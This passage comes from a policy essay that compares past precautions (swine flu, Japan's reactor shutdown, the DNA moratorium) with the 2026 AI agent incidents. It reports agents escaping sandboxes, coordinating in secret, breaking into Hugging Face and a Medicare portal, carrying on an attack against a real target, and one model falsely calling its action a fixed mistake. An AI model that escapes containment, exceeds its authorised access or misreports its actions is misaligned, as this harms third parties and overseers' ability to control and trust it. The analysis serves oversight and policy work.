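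Clinics vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks. Doctors then began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can cause paralysis, in vaccinated people. By mid-December they had reported 107 cases, six of them fatal. According to Hansen and Tickner, the rate was between one in 100,000 and one in 200,000 among vaccinated people and below one in a million among others. At those rates, there would be 225 to 450 cases among 45 million vaccinated people, compared with fewer than 45 among the same number of unvaccinated people. The government halted the programme on 16 December, and the pandemic never came.

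Lawsuits and settlements brought the total cost to roughly $225 million, which raises the break-even chance of a pandemic to about 12%. Sencer and Millar still hold that officials should do too much rather than too little when people might die. They were defending their own decision, but Hansen and Tickner, who classed the case as a false alarm, also doubt that it was wrong given what people knew in March. The decision to go ahead in October is harder to defend. By then the vaccine existed, and the government could have kept it refrigerated for a small part of the cost, though a sudden outbreak would then have reached some people before they were vaccinated.

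### Japan switches off its reactors

An earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011. Over the next 14 months every other reactor in Japan stopped, mostly because operators shut them down for routine maintenance and did not get permission to restart them. Power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead. According to the Washington Examiner's *Shutdown of nuclear after Fukushima caused more deaths than the accident itself* (2019), electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions.

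Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, tried to measure how this affected people's health. Electricity prices rose much more in regions that had relied more heavily on nuclear power. They used these regional differences to estimate how much people cut their electricity use when prices rose, and whether more of them then died in very cold weather. They estimated that higher prices led to about 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which had about 28% of the population.

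In a research brief on the study, Neidell and colleagues compare this with the toll of the accident, citing an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projection of 130 from radiation, 1,362 altogether. The figure for the cities is slightly smaller, so the claim that the shutdown killed more people than the accident depends on extending the result to the rest of the country. The national figure would be about 4,600 if the same rate applied everywhere, but it might not, because people in small towns may live in different houses and heat them with different fuels.

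The comparison has two other weaknesses. About 90% of the deaths attributed to the accident came from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution, so the study mostly compares one precaution with another. The shutdown also came too late to prevent the March 2011 accident, so it should be compared with the later accidents it prevented, and nobody knows how many those were.

By the study's estimate, the shutdown caused 4,600 deaths in four years, or about 1,150 a year. To prevent as many deaths as it caused, it would have had to avert an accident as deadly as Fukushima about every 14 months, or about every four years if we count only the deaths in the 21 cities. Japan had been running commercial reactors for more than four decades and had suffered one such accident. On deaths alone, a long shutdown of every reactor looks like a bad decision, even if the estimate is several times too high.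 This comparison leaves out the contaminated land and the people who lost their homes. It also leaves out illness caused by burning more fossil fuel, which would strengthen the case against the shutdown.

Neidell and colleagues published a revised version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, in the *Journal of Health Economics* in 2021. In the abstract, they no longer say that the shutdown killed more people than the accident, though they still find that higher electricity prices increased deaths in very cold weather. The finding doesn't mean that Japan should have kept every reactor running in 2011. The government could have inspected the plants in order of risk, restarted the safest within months and helped poorer households with their heating bills.

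### What kept precaution cheap

The moratorium of 1974 did little harm, largely because it was narrow. Berg's committee asked biologists to put off only two types of experiment. Japan, by contrast, shut down the nuclear plants that had supplied nearly a third of its electricity, and almost every household paid more for power. The swine flu programme was meant for about 200 million people, so if it had gone ahead in full, even a very rare side effect would have injured hundreds.

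The moratorium also had a natural end, because everyone knew a conference would decide whether to lift it. Ford's programme had no date by which the virus had to reappear, and Japan's shutdown had no deadline for an inspector to answer. A review date only works if somebody has the authority to change the rule on that date. The biologists at Asilomar had wanted regular reviews but waited thirty months for the first revision of the guidelines.

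Whether a mistaken precaution can be undone also matters. A postponed experiment can go ahead later, and stored vaccine can be used or thrown away, but nobody can take back an injection. Japan's reactor shutdowns fell in between. Engineers could restart a reactor fairly soon, but operators also needed the consent of a new regulator and local politicians, and a decade after the accident only about ten of the country's 54 reactors had restarted. Officials who choose a precaution because it is reversible should therefore ask who would have to agree to reverse it.

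These features limit the harm done by an unnecessary precaution, but they do not make a precaution effective when the danger is real. Biologists accepted the moratorium partly because its narrow scope left out weapons and commercial uses, which were what worried some critics most. A short pause also leaves little time to learn. The seven months before Asilomar produced a plan for containment but very little new evidence about the risk. That evidence came later, from thousands of experiments that scientists did under the guidelines, and it let the NIH relax them. A complete ban would have prevented those experiments, which were the best way to find out that a ban was unnecessary.

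## The AI incidents of 2026 as early warnings

In 2026 AI companies paused some of their experiments after AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, whereas the biologists of 1974 paused theirs before anything had gone wrong. An agent is a model that carries out a long task on a computer without step-by-step instructions. The break-ins happened while companies were testing or training agents. Some facts are still disputed, but there are enough published dates to ask what the BSE inquiry asked about officials, including what they noticed, when they noticed it and whom they told.

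### Two months of signs at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and ran them in a "sandbox", an environment meant to have no open route to the internet. The models escaped, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for material that would help them pass the test.

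The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August lists signs of trouble going back to May:

- **12–13 May:** agents in training runs began leaving each other messages on a shared internal server, which nobody had intended.
- **About 26 May:** an internal team saw an agent using these messages, and also saw forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a security test and found the agents' messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
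- **4–5 July:** the agents' activity crashed the server. Staff found that agents had gained an administrator's control of it, took it offline and blocked the flaws they knew about.
- **7 July:** OpenAI restarted its security tests. Agents reached the internet the next day.

The managers responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the messages in early July, or did not see why they mattered. Similarly, after the first Davis-Besse incident, engineers understood the danger but nobody told the people running other reactors. OpenAI's staff had about six weeks between the first sighting and the attack.

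OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some of these signals. It is hard to judge the on-call staff without knowing how many similar alerts they handled that month, though stopping one test would have caused very little disruption. The restart on 7 July is harder to defend. By then staff knew that agents had taken over a server, but they had fixed only the flaws the agents had already used, and the agents found another. American regulators took a similar risk when they let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote its software.

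Hugging Face detected the attack itself. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it reported the intrusion to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, its staff were following up a new alert when they found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had left behind. The two companies then realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

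### How long the news took to travel

Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company checked 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had got into real organisations' systems. The six runs made up three incidents, the earliest in April. In the worst, Claude obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The tests ran in an environment belonging to an outside firm, Irregular. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding between the two firms.

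Irregular told other AI developers about the problem in late July, including Google, whose Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May. According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, Google confirmed this in September, after the Wall Street Journal reported it.

In the fourth case, which was not a security test, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then found a way into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November to reconstruct what followed.

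| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told those affected | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic models and three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July (two of the three) | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini and three companies | May | Late July | No date given | 18 September |
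| OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |

In the two slowest cases with full dates, most of the delay came before the company knew about the incident. Anthropic took at least 85 days to find its first incident and three more days to start telling the victims. OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the Medicare breach and at least 29 to report it, 84 days in all. Both companies had the records but had not examined them closely enough. Britain's agriculture ministry, by contrast, knew about BSE for nearly a year and a half before the Chief Medical Officer heard about it. Requiring companies to report what they know would have shortened the Medicare delay by a few weeks at most, and Anthropic's by almost nothing.

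Victims do not always notice incidents either. Hugging Face did, but it is a technology company with its own investigators. The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing, and neither had the Australian government. The known incidents are therefore the ones that companies looked for, found and disclosed, voluntarily or under pressure.

OpenAI attributed the last 29 days of the Medicare delay to wanting to give the Australians a complete account. It now says it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). It eventually emailed an inbox for tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, checked the inbox once a day and opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the Prime Minister's office heard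 about it nine days after the email. Bot Mutiny also cites a Guardian report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, earlier that month and did not mention the breach. The government was also slow, but it had no reason to expect such serious news from that inbox.

ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google gave a different reason for its silence, saying it did not need to announce the breaches because its safety checks had worked as intended. Gemini did stop each time, but only after a test had let it into three real companies. Other developers could have used that information whether or not anyone was harmed.

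The events of late July show how useful such an announcement can be. Within about ten days, OpenAI's admission on 21 July had exposed a fault that affected several of its rivals. Anthropic started checking on 23 July and told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular had alerted the other developers by the end of the month. If OpenAI had told its rivals in late May that its agents were getting onto the internet, they might have started checking eight weeks earlier.

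### More incidents than the companies had announced

On 29 July OpenAI (2026) announced that it was assessing the agents' behaviour with two outside research groups: METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main goal seemed to be to understand how the test was scored.

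Their 91-page review came out on 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. They could explain how the agents worked together that week, but their remit didn't include the warnings of May and June or the decision to keep testing. A BSE inquiry with similar limits would have started in March 1996 and left out the earlier warnings.

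The number of known incidents then rose quickly. Anthropic reported a fourth incident of its own in September. On 1 October Reuters reported that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI. The state says in its complaint that the company admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI had made only 27 such incidents public by then. Losing control of an agent does not always mean a successful attack, and no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared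 to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has found, and that it would keep sharing information with the state.

California wants the court to order changes and to fine each of the two defendants $2,500 for every violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would pay $200,000. That is too little to deter a large company, as was the fine proposed after Three Mile Island, but the court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the fine.

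### Pauses, and a model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI shut down the research model within days. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of that model and others derived from it. In August it announced a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI also tightened its security, but this did not fully work. On 20 September an agent in a training run allegedly got out of its sandbox again and consulted an outside chatbot. California says OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours, because nothing stopped it automatically and human reviewers had to step in. Detection is much less useful if the dangerous activity continues while people decide what to do.

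OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models with access to software tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A few days later it dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its assignments in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Dropping the release is the best evidence that the company took the warnings seriously, because delaying a flagship model costs far more than writing a report.

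Anthropic stopped all its security tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. It later halted some training and strengthened its security, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database.

Each AI company decided for itself what to pause and when it had learned enough to restart, whereas the biologists of 1974 left it to a conference to end their moratorium. In November OpenAI began a pilot scheme that gives METR, Apollo Research and two other outside groups access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material for security reasons or to protect its intellectual property. This is still broader access than METR and Redwood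 had when they reviewed the Hugging Face attack.

### Who had warned, and who reassured

A forum of four British regulators, covering competition, finance, personal data and communications, described this kind of behaviour before it happened. Its foresight paper on AI agents, published in late March 2026, said that "spontaneous and hidden agentic collusion might occur at scale". GlobalCapital's *The UK needs better AI governance* calls this an "eerie early warning", and OpenAI's agents did begin leaving each other messages about six weeks later. But the passage was mainly about agents that compete in markets, such as trading agents, and might secretly coordinate their strategies. Foresight papers also describe many possible futures, and people remember the ones that come true. The regulators were right that agents might cooperate without being told to, but their paper would have given a security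 team in April little idea which server to watch.

After the Hugging Face attack, warnings came from inside the industry. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition in late July asking for a way to slow development. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary) also quotes Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent. He saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" and did not think the industry was on course to make that risk acceptable.

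On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the industry should slow down. He warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards (BNN Bloomberg, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026).

Sceptics have long dismissed such statements as marketing, because a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. That suspicion is reasonable when a chief executive's company is about to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic and OpenAI both were. It is much weaker when the warning comes from an employee who resigns, and it has little force against the fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, who wrote to its president on 16 September. Forty-two fellows and foreign members signed at first, and almost 200 researchers had eventually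 signed. They asked the society to tell the government and the press that the pace of AI development was an "emergency", Times Higher Education reports.

The signatories based their letter on AI's progress in mathematics rather than on the break-ins. An OpenAI model had recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and they said AI models were now working at the level of the best human mathematicians in many areas. They inferred that the models were probably about as strong in other technical fields, including cybersecurity and the development of biological weapons. The signatories can judge the mathematics better than almost anyone, but their inference about biology is much less secure, because developing a pathogen requires a laboratory, while a proof can be checked on paper. The summer's incidents already supported their inference about cybersecurity.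 They also feared that by the time the danger was obvious to everyone, it might be too late to act, which is the Collingridge dilemma again.

Politicians were divided. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, called the Medicare breach "obviously unacceptable" and told Altman of his government's "extreme concern", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). His deputy, Marles, was more reassuring, saying the portal held only summary figures about medical services and no personal data on Australia's 27 million people, as reported in The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*. In the United States, President Trump rejected limits on AI and said he worried more about losing the lead over China. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia also opposed new rules, partly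 on the grounds that companies could regulate themselves.

Marles's statement was a better kind of reassurance than John Gummer's promise that British beef was "perfectly safe". Marles made a narrow claim about what one portal contained, which investigators could check. OpenAI's own review also found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. Nobody could similarly check a general promise that companies will regulate themselves.

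Some commentators thought the alarm over Medicare was overdone. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) pointed out that the portal existed to provide statistics to the public, and that OpenAI's published account did not support Albanese's claim that the agent had also written files to a government server. The government was right about the files, however. OpenAI had said in its email of 10 September that the model created a small test file on the server and read it back.

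### Near misses or badly run tests?

Some people see the incidents as near misses that reveal a hazard that will grow as models improve. Others see them as the result of mistakes in how companies set up their tests, which the companies found and corrected. There is good evidence for both views, but it comes largely from different companies.

Anthropic's and Google's incidents mostly support the second view. Irregular's test environment had internet access by mistake, and *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro) points out that the same firm had run the tests behind incidents at OpenAI and Meta. In one Gemini case and one Claude case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Anthropic had told Claude to break in and that nothing outside the exercise was reachable, so it was fairly natural for the model to treat whatever it found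 as part of the exercise. Anthropic calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the set-up around the model was more at fault than the model's aims. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) likewise blames human error. The incidents were also rare at Anthropic, occurring in six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those it checked.

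Even there, the set-up does not explain everything. In all four runs of its worst incident, Claude Opus 4.7 worked out that the system was real, but it carried on. A newer model, Mythos 5, noted early in its run that its next step would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date was in 2026.

OpenAI's cases fit the second view much less well. Its sandbox had controls, but the agents got past them through previously unknown flaws. Nobody had told the Medicare agent to break into anything. It was doing ordinary research of the kind many people now give to AI, met a refusal and found a way round it. A better-designed hacking test would not have prevented that. OpenAI says the safeguards in its commercial products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe, and the Medicare agent also lacked the usual safeguards.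 This is some comfort for customers, but companies will go on testing and training models without those safeguards, so the danger will remain inside the companies.

The harm so far has been small. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be related to the tests, and its chief executive saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. But the harm a near miss causes is a poor measure of how serious it is, since the stuck valve at Davis-Besse hurt nobody either.

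A growing count does not prove that the hazard is growing either. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days did not make an industry pattern, though they showed that the risk was no longer hypothetical. By October four large companies had reported break-ins, which looks more like a pattern. But the total jumped after July largely because companies had started looking for them. Recorded BSE cases also rose once farmers had to report them.

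The evidence conflicts on whether newer models misbehave more often in the same test. Of the three Claude models, only the latest stopped when it identified its target as real, though Anthropic warns against concluding much from three incidents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, found that the newer of two OpenAI models behaved worse. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment, unprompted, in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The test was simulated and the institute had switched off OpenAI's security filters for Astra, so the figures don't measure how often a customer's copy would do this. They do suggest that a more capable model can be more than four times as likely to overstep.

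The institute had also reported in August that models with live internet access, including Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to put malicious code into real software and posed as real people to do it. According to GlobalCapital, one model, when asked why, falsely said that its action was a mistake it had fixed. If models give false accounts of what they have done, companies have to find incidents by reading the records, as Anthropic did in July, rather than by asking the models.

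On this evidence, the tests were badly run and the hazard is real. Irregular has fixed the faults it knew of, which may well be enough for the Gemini cases. At OpenAI, agents got out again after repairs in early July, and allegedly once more after security was then tightened, so treating any single repair as final would be unwise.

The incidents give less support to the more extreme predictions. Anthropic saw no sign in its cases of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and METR thought the OpenAI agents were mostly trying to understand how the test worked. The agents were trying to complete tasks people had set them, but by means nobody had allowed. This is a good reason to worry about containment, and it shows that agents can do damage without any hostile purpose, but it is very little help in judging whether the chance of human extinction is 10% or 0.1%.

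## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

The break-ins of 2026 resemble the Davis-Besse and 737 MAX cases in that people inside an organisation saw the problem before the worst happened. Such resemblances are easy to find and to overrate. The table lists the main cases, including two in which the feared harm never came. The delay is the time from the first clear warning to the first serious measure, or to the accident if nobody acted before it.

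| Case | First clear warning | Delay | Who held the information | Who paid | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | A Philadelphia panel's advice, 1817 | 35 years to an effective law | Engineers and boat crews, later Congress | Passengers and crews | Yearly pressure tests and licensed engineers (1852) |
| Thalidomide | Nerve damage in German patients, 1959 | About two years to withdrawal | The makers and some doctors | Children and their families | Stricter drug approval in the United States (1962) |
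| BSE | A laboratory identifies the disease, November 1986 | 20 months to a feed ban, 36 to an offal ban | MAFF | Victims of vCJD, farmers and taxpayers | A separate food agency (2000) |
| Three Mile Island | The Davis-Besse incident, September 1977 | 18 months to the accident | The manufacturer and the regulator | Mainly the plant's owner | Inspection by the industry itself (1979) |
| 737 MAX | A simulator test, 2012 | About seven years to the grounding | Boeing | 346 passengers and crew | A duty to disclose safety information (2020) |
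| Recombinant DNA | Biologists' own worries, 1973 | About a year to the pause | The researchers | The researchers, through delays | Laboratory guidelines (1976) |
| Swine flu | Infections at an army base, early 1976 | Weeks | Federal health officials | Vaccinated people who fell ill, and taxpayers | An end to the vaccinations (December 1976) |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Forbidden internet access, about 26 May 2026 | About six weeks to the attack | OpenAI | Hugging Face, and OpenAI through its pauses | Voluntary pauses and a lawsuit |

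Boeing's case is the closest to OpenAI's, because outsiders could not act on information that only the company had. In most of the disasters, the people who had the warning were not the ones harmed. Steamboat crews are a partial exception, since they knew that low water in the boiler was dangerous and often died in the explosions.

The table cannot show how often a warning leads to a disaster. Suppose 1,000 projects each produce one worried memo and ten of them end badly. A historian who studies those ten will find a neglected memo every time, but a manager who receives such a memo faces only a 1% chance of disaster. This selection bias affects nearly all writing about disasters, because people choose which disasters to study after they happen. Adding two false alarms helps only a little, because those are famous too. A fair test would need a list of every warning, including the unremarkable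 ones. AI companies could make such a list more easily than historians can, because their monitoring tools record each alert. The list would show what fraction of alerts OpenAI's on-call staff ignored.

### What 43 studies took from nuclear history

Scholars have compared AI with many older technologies. Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues, in *Good governance as a response to discontents?*, ask what its governance can learn from other emerging technologies. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* looks at early nuclear weapons, biotechnology and lie detectors, and concludes that self-policing by experts "is never enough" to earn public trust. Nuclear history has had the most thorough treatment. Hatz sorts her 43 works by the problem they address:

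- **The early years of a new technology.** These works mostly cover the period from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failure of the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead. One lesson for AI is that rivals will not accept a rule that fixes one country's advantage.
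- **International security.** Some authors adapt the theory of deterrence. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", no country would try to dominate through AI because its rivals could sabotage its data centres. Others want governments to control advanced chips roughly as they control uranium.
- **International institutions.** Many authors consider a version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Most of them also explain why it would struggle, since software is much harder to inspect than uranium and changes faster than an international body can.
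- **Safety rules within a country.** These authors draw on nuclear power more than on weapons. They suggest that developers should have to show that a risk is below a fixed limit, and should decide in advance which events count as reportable incidents. Hatz calls this group "quite optimistic".

Critics have good objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military equipment, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled the early nuclear work. Experts disagree about the dangers of AI, and nobody knows how fast it will advance. Some writers Hatz reviews add that no one can check what a different policy would have done, and that the surviving historical records may be biased.

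Hatz answers that an analogy can be useful without being close. It can supply concepts, such as deterrence, for describing exactly how two situations differ. It can help people avoid policies that failed, or that worked only because of conditions AI lacks. It can also make bold proposals respectable. Governments seriously discussed international ownership of nuclear materials in 1946, so a similar proposal for computing power is hard to dismiss as unthinkable.

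This is a sensible defence, but her selection of works was biased towards it. She included only works that engaged with a nuclear case or theory and drew recommendations for AI from it. People who find the analogy useless seldom write such works, so the 43 were unlikely to show that it is useless. She cites the critics, but mostly from outside her sample. Her third use also needs care, because the Baruch Plan failed, and a precedent for discussing an idea is not evidence that the idea would work.

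Nobody appears to have published a sustained comparison of BSE with AI regulation. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a law review article on California's vetoed AI bill, comes nearest with its discussion of the American meat laws of 1906. Computer scientists use the words "mad cow" for a technical fault. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) explains that models trained on their own output lose quality and variety with each round, and that researchers named this after the disease cattle got from eating cattle. The name has no bearing on regulation. The comparison with BSE therefore has to start from the history itself, and it has had none of the criticism that the nuclear comparison has received.

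### Likenesses with BSE

MAFF had to promote farming and protect people who ate farm products. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has a similar pair of jobs. The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) opens with the prime minister calling AI "the defining opportunity of our generation". In May 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister in the department, told MPs that the government wanted AI to be "developed responsibly, and developed here", as quoted in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. After the Hugging Face attack, a UK parliamentary committee wrote to Narayan, by then minister for AI, to ask what rules there were for reporting such incidents and whether he thought them adequate. So the same minister wants companies to build in Britain and has to say whether they are safe enough.

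The likeness is real, but the science department has so far shown a different weakness. MAFF had the power to ban feed and offal but used it late. The department's AI Security Institute tests new models only because companies have agreed to let it, and it cannot keep a model off the market. The institute has been more open than MAFF, which forbade its own laboratory to talk about BSE. It published its finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment. There would be reason to worry about a second MAFF if ministers started to edit or delay such results.

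The second supposed similarity, that the producer holds the information, does not fit BSE well. In 1987 a ministry kept the information secret, and farmers and feed companies knew less than officials did. Boeing and the makers of thalidomide are better precedents. The difference affects the remedy, because a freedom of information law can open a ministry's files but not a private company's.

In The Straits Times' *Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI* (2026), Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, proposes closing this gap by legally requiring companies to write incident reports and to tell anyone whose computers a rogue agent has entered. He complains that AI has fewer safety rules than a carton of milk, but AI is also harder to regulate than the comparison suggests. An inspector can buy a carton and test it without the dairy's help, whereas nobody outside an AI company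 can examine an unreleased model unless the company allows it.

The European Union's AI Act already requires some incident reports, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that this duty has important limits. It illustrates the risk that incidents go unreported with the breach of the Australian health portal and another incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a software distribution service.

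BSE also did its damage slowly. Cleeland counted 164 British deaths when she wrote her case study, and 14 more have followed, decades after the main exposure. The AI break-ins were much faster, with agents inside other people's computers within hours or days. But other harms from AI could well be slow. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare transport with social media. When a vehicle fails, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and its maker's reputation suffers at once. But researchers still disagree about what social media has done to its users, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

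Slow harms from AI would be harder to detect than vCJD. Doctors noticed vCJD and the effects of thalidomide because the patients were so unusual. If chatbots made a common problem such as loneliness slightly more common, no doctor would see an unusual patient. To detect the increase, someone would need to have started measuring loneliness before chatbots arrived, which would be the equivalent of the abattoir survey that MAFF never did.

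### Differences that weaken the comparison

British beef farmers also competed abroad, but foreign governments refused British beef once they recognised the danger. Governments have less reason to refuse an American or Chinese AI model, because they would give up a tool that their rivals will keep using. Competition can even undermine efforts to be safe. Hatz describes a mathematical model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety sometimes raises total risk, because it encourages competitors to release less mature systems sooner.

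Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about a race between countries. They argue that accidents mostly hurt the country that was careless, as with nuclear power, so governments have no reason to compete by lowering standards. They call nuclear weapons "the wrong analogy" for accidents of this kind. That was a reasonable view in 2025, but the events of 2026 count against it. An agent from OpenAI, an American company, got into an Australian government portal, and Australia had no say in how the agent was trained. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside deliberate cyberattacks on foreign countries, but nobody ordered this intrusion, and their argument doesn't obviously cover accidents that cross borders over the internet.

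American officials also had time to plan for BSE because, as Aldy and Viscusi note, the disease appeared in Britain first. No country is likely to have that time with AI, because a company can release a model almost everywhere on the same day.

There is no agreed measure of harm from AI either. MAFF could count sick cattle, and economists could later work out steamboat deaths per mile travelled. For AI, even the number of incidents depends on who is counting, as the gap between OpenAI's public total and California's showed. Test scores can't substitute for a measure of harm. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that GPT-4, a model from 2023, reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, which showed very little about whether it could practise law. Exams reward recall, and the harder parts of a lawyer's job have no set answers to mark against. Similarly, a low score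 on a hacking exam would be somewhat reassuring, but nobody can convert it into an expected number of stolen records, so there are no reliable figures for the kind of break-even calculation that worked for sick cattle.

The last difference is that an AI model may respond to signs that it is being tested, which has no counterpart in the older cases. A boiler behaves the same way in an inspector's test as on the river, and a prion does the same thing in a laboratory mouse whether or not anyone is watching. People usually fear that a model will behave well in the test and badly afterwards. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model instead went ahead with a real attack after concluding that it was in a simulation. Either way, a good test result is weaker evidence of behaviour in use than it would be for a machine that cannot tell the two apart.

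Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as "a mere engineering problem". They point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI models to look for deception. This is an advantage over vets, who had no test for BSE in live cattle. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a system has to perform well in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. If a robot sent to buy paperclips stole them to save time, its owner would switch it off and redesign it. OpenAI did switch off its research model. But the agents in these cases gained access that nobody had given them, and one allegedly did so after OpenAI had tightened its security.

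### Twenty months at the pace of AI

A common measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks a model can complete, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), and Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), both found that this length was doubling about every four months. If that continues, the length will grow by a factor of 2^(n/4) during a delay of n months.

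| Delay | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| From OpenAI's Medicare breach to its email to Australia | 2.8 | 0.7 | 1.6 times |
| From BSE's identification to the feed ban | 20 | 5 | 32 times |
| From BSE's identification to the offal ban | 36 | 9 | 512 times |

If AI models could manage one-hour tasks when the warning came, their successors would manage 32-hour tasks, most of a working week, by the time of the feed ban. By the offal ban, they would manage 512-hour tasks, or about three months of full-time work. So a government as slow as Britain's was in the 1980s would be writing rules for models that companies had long since replaced.

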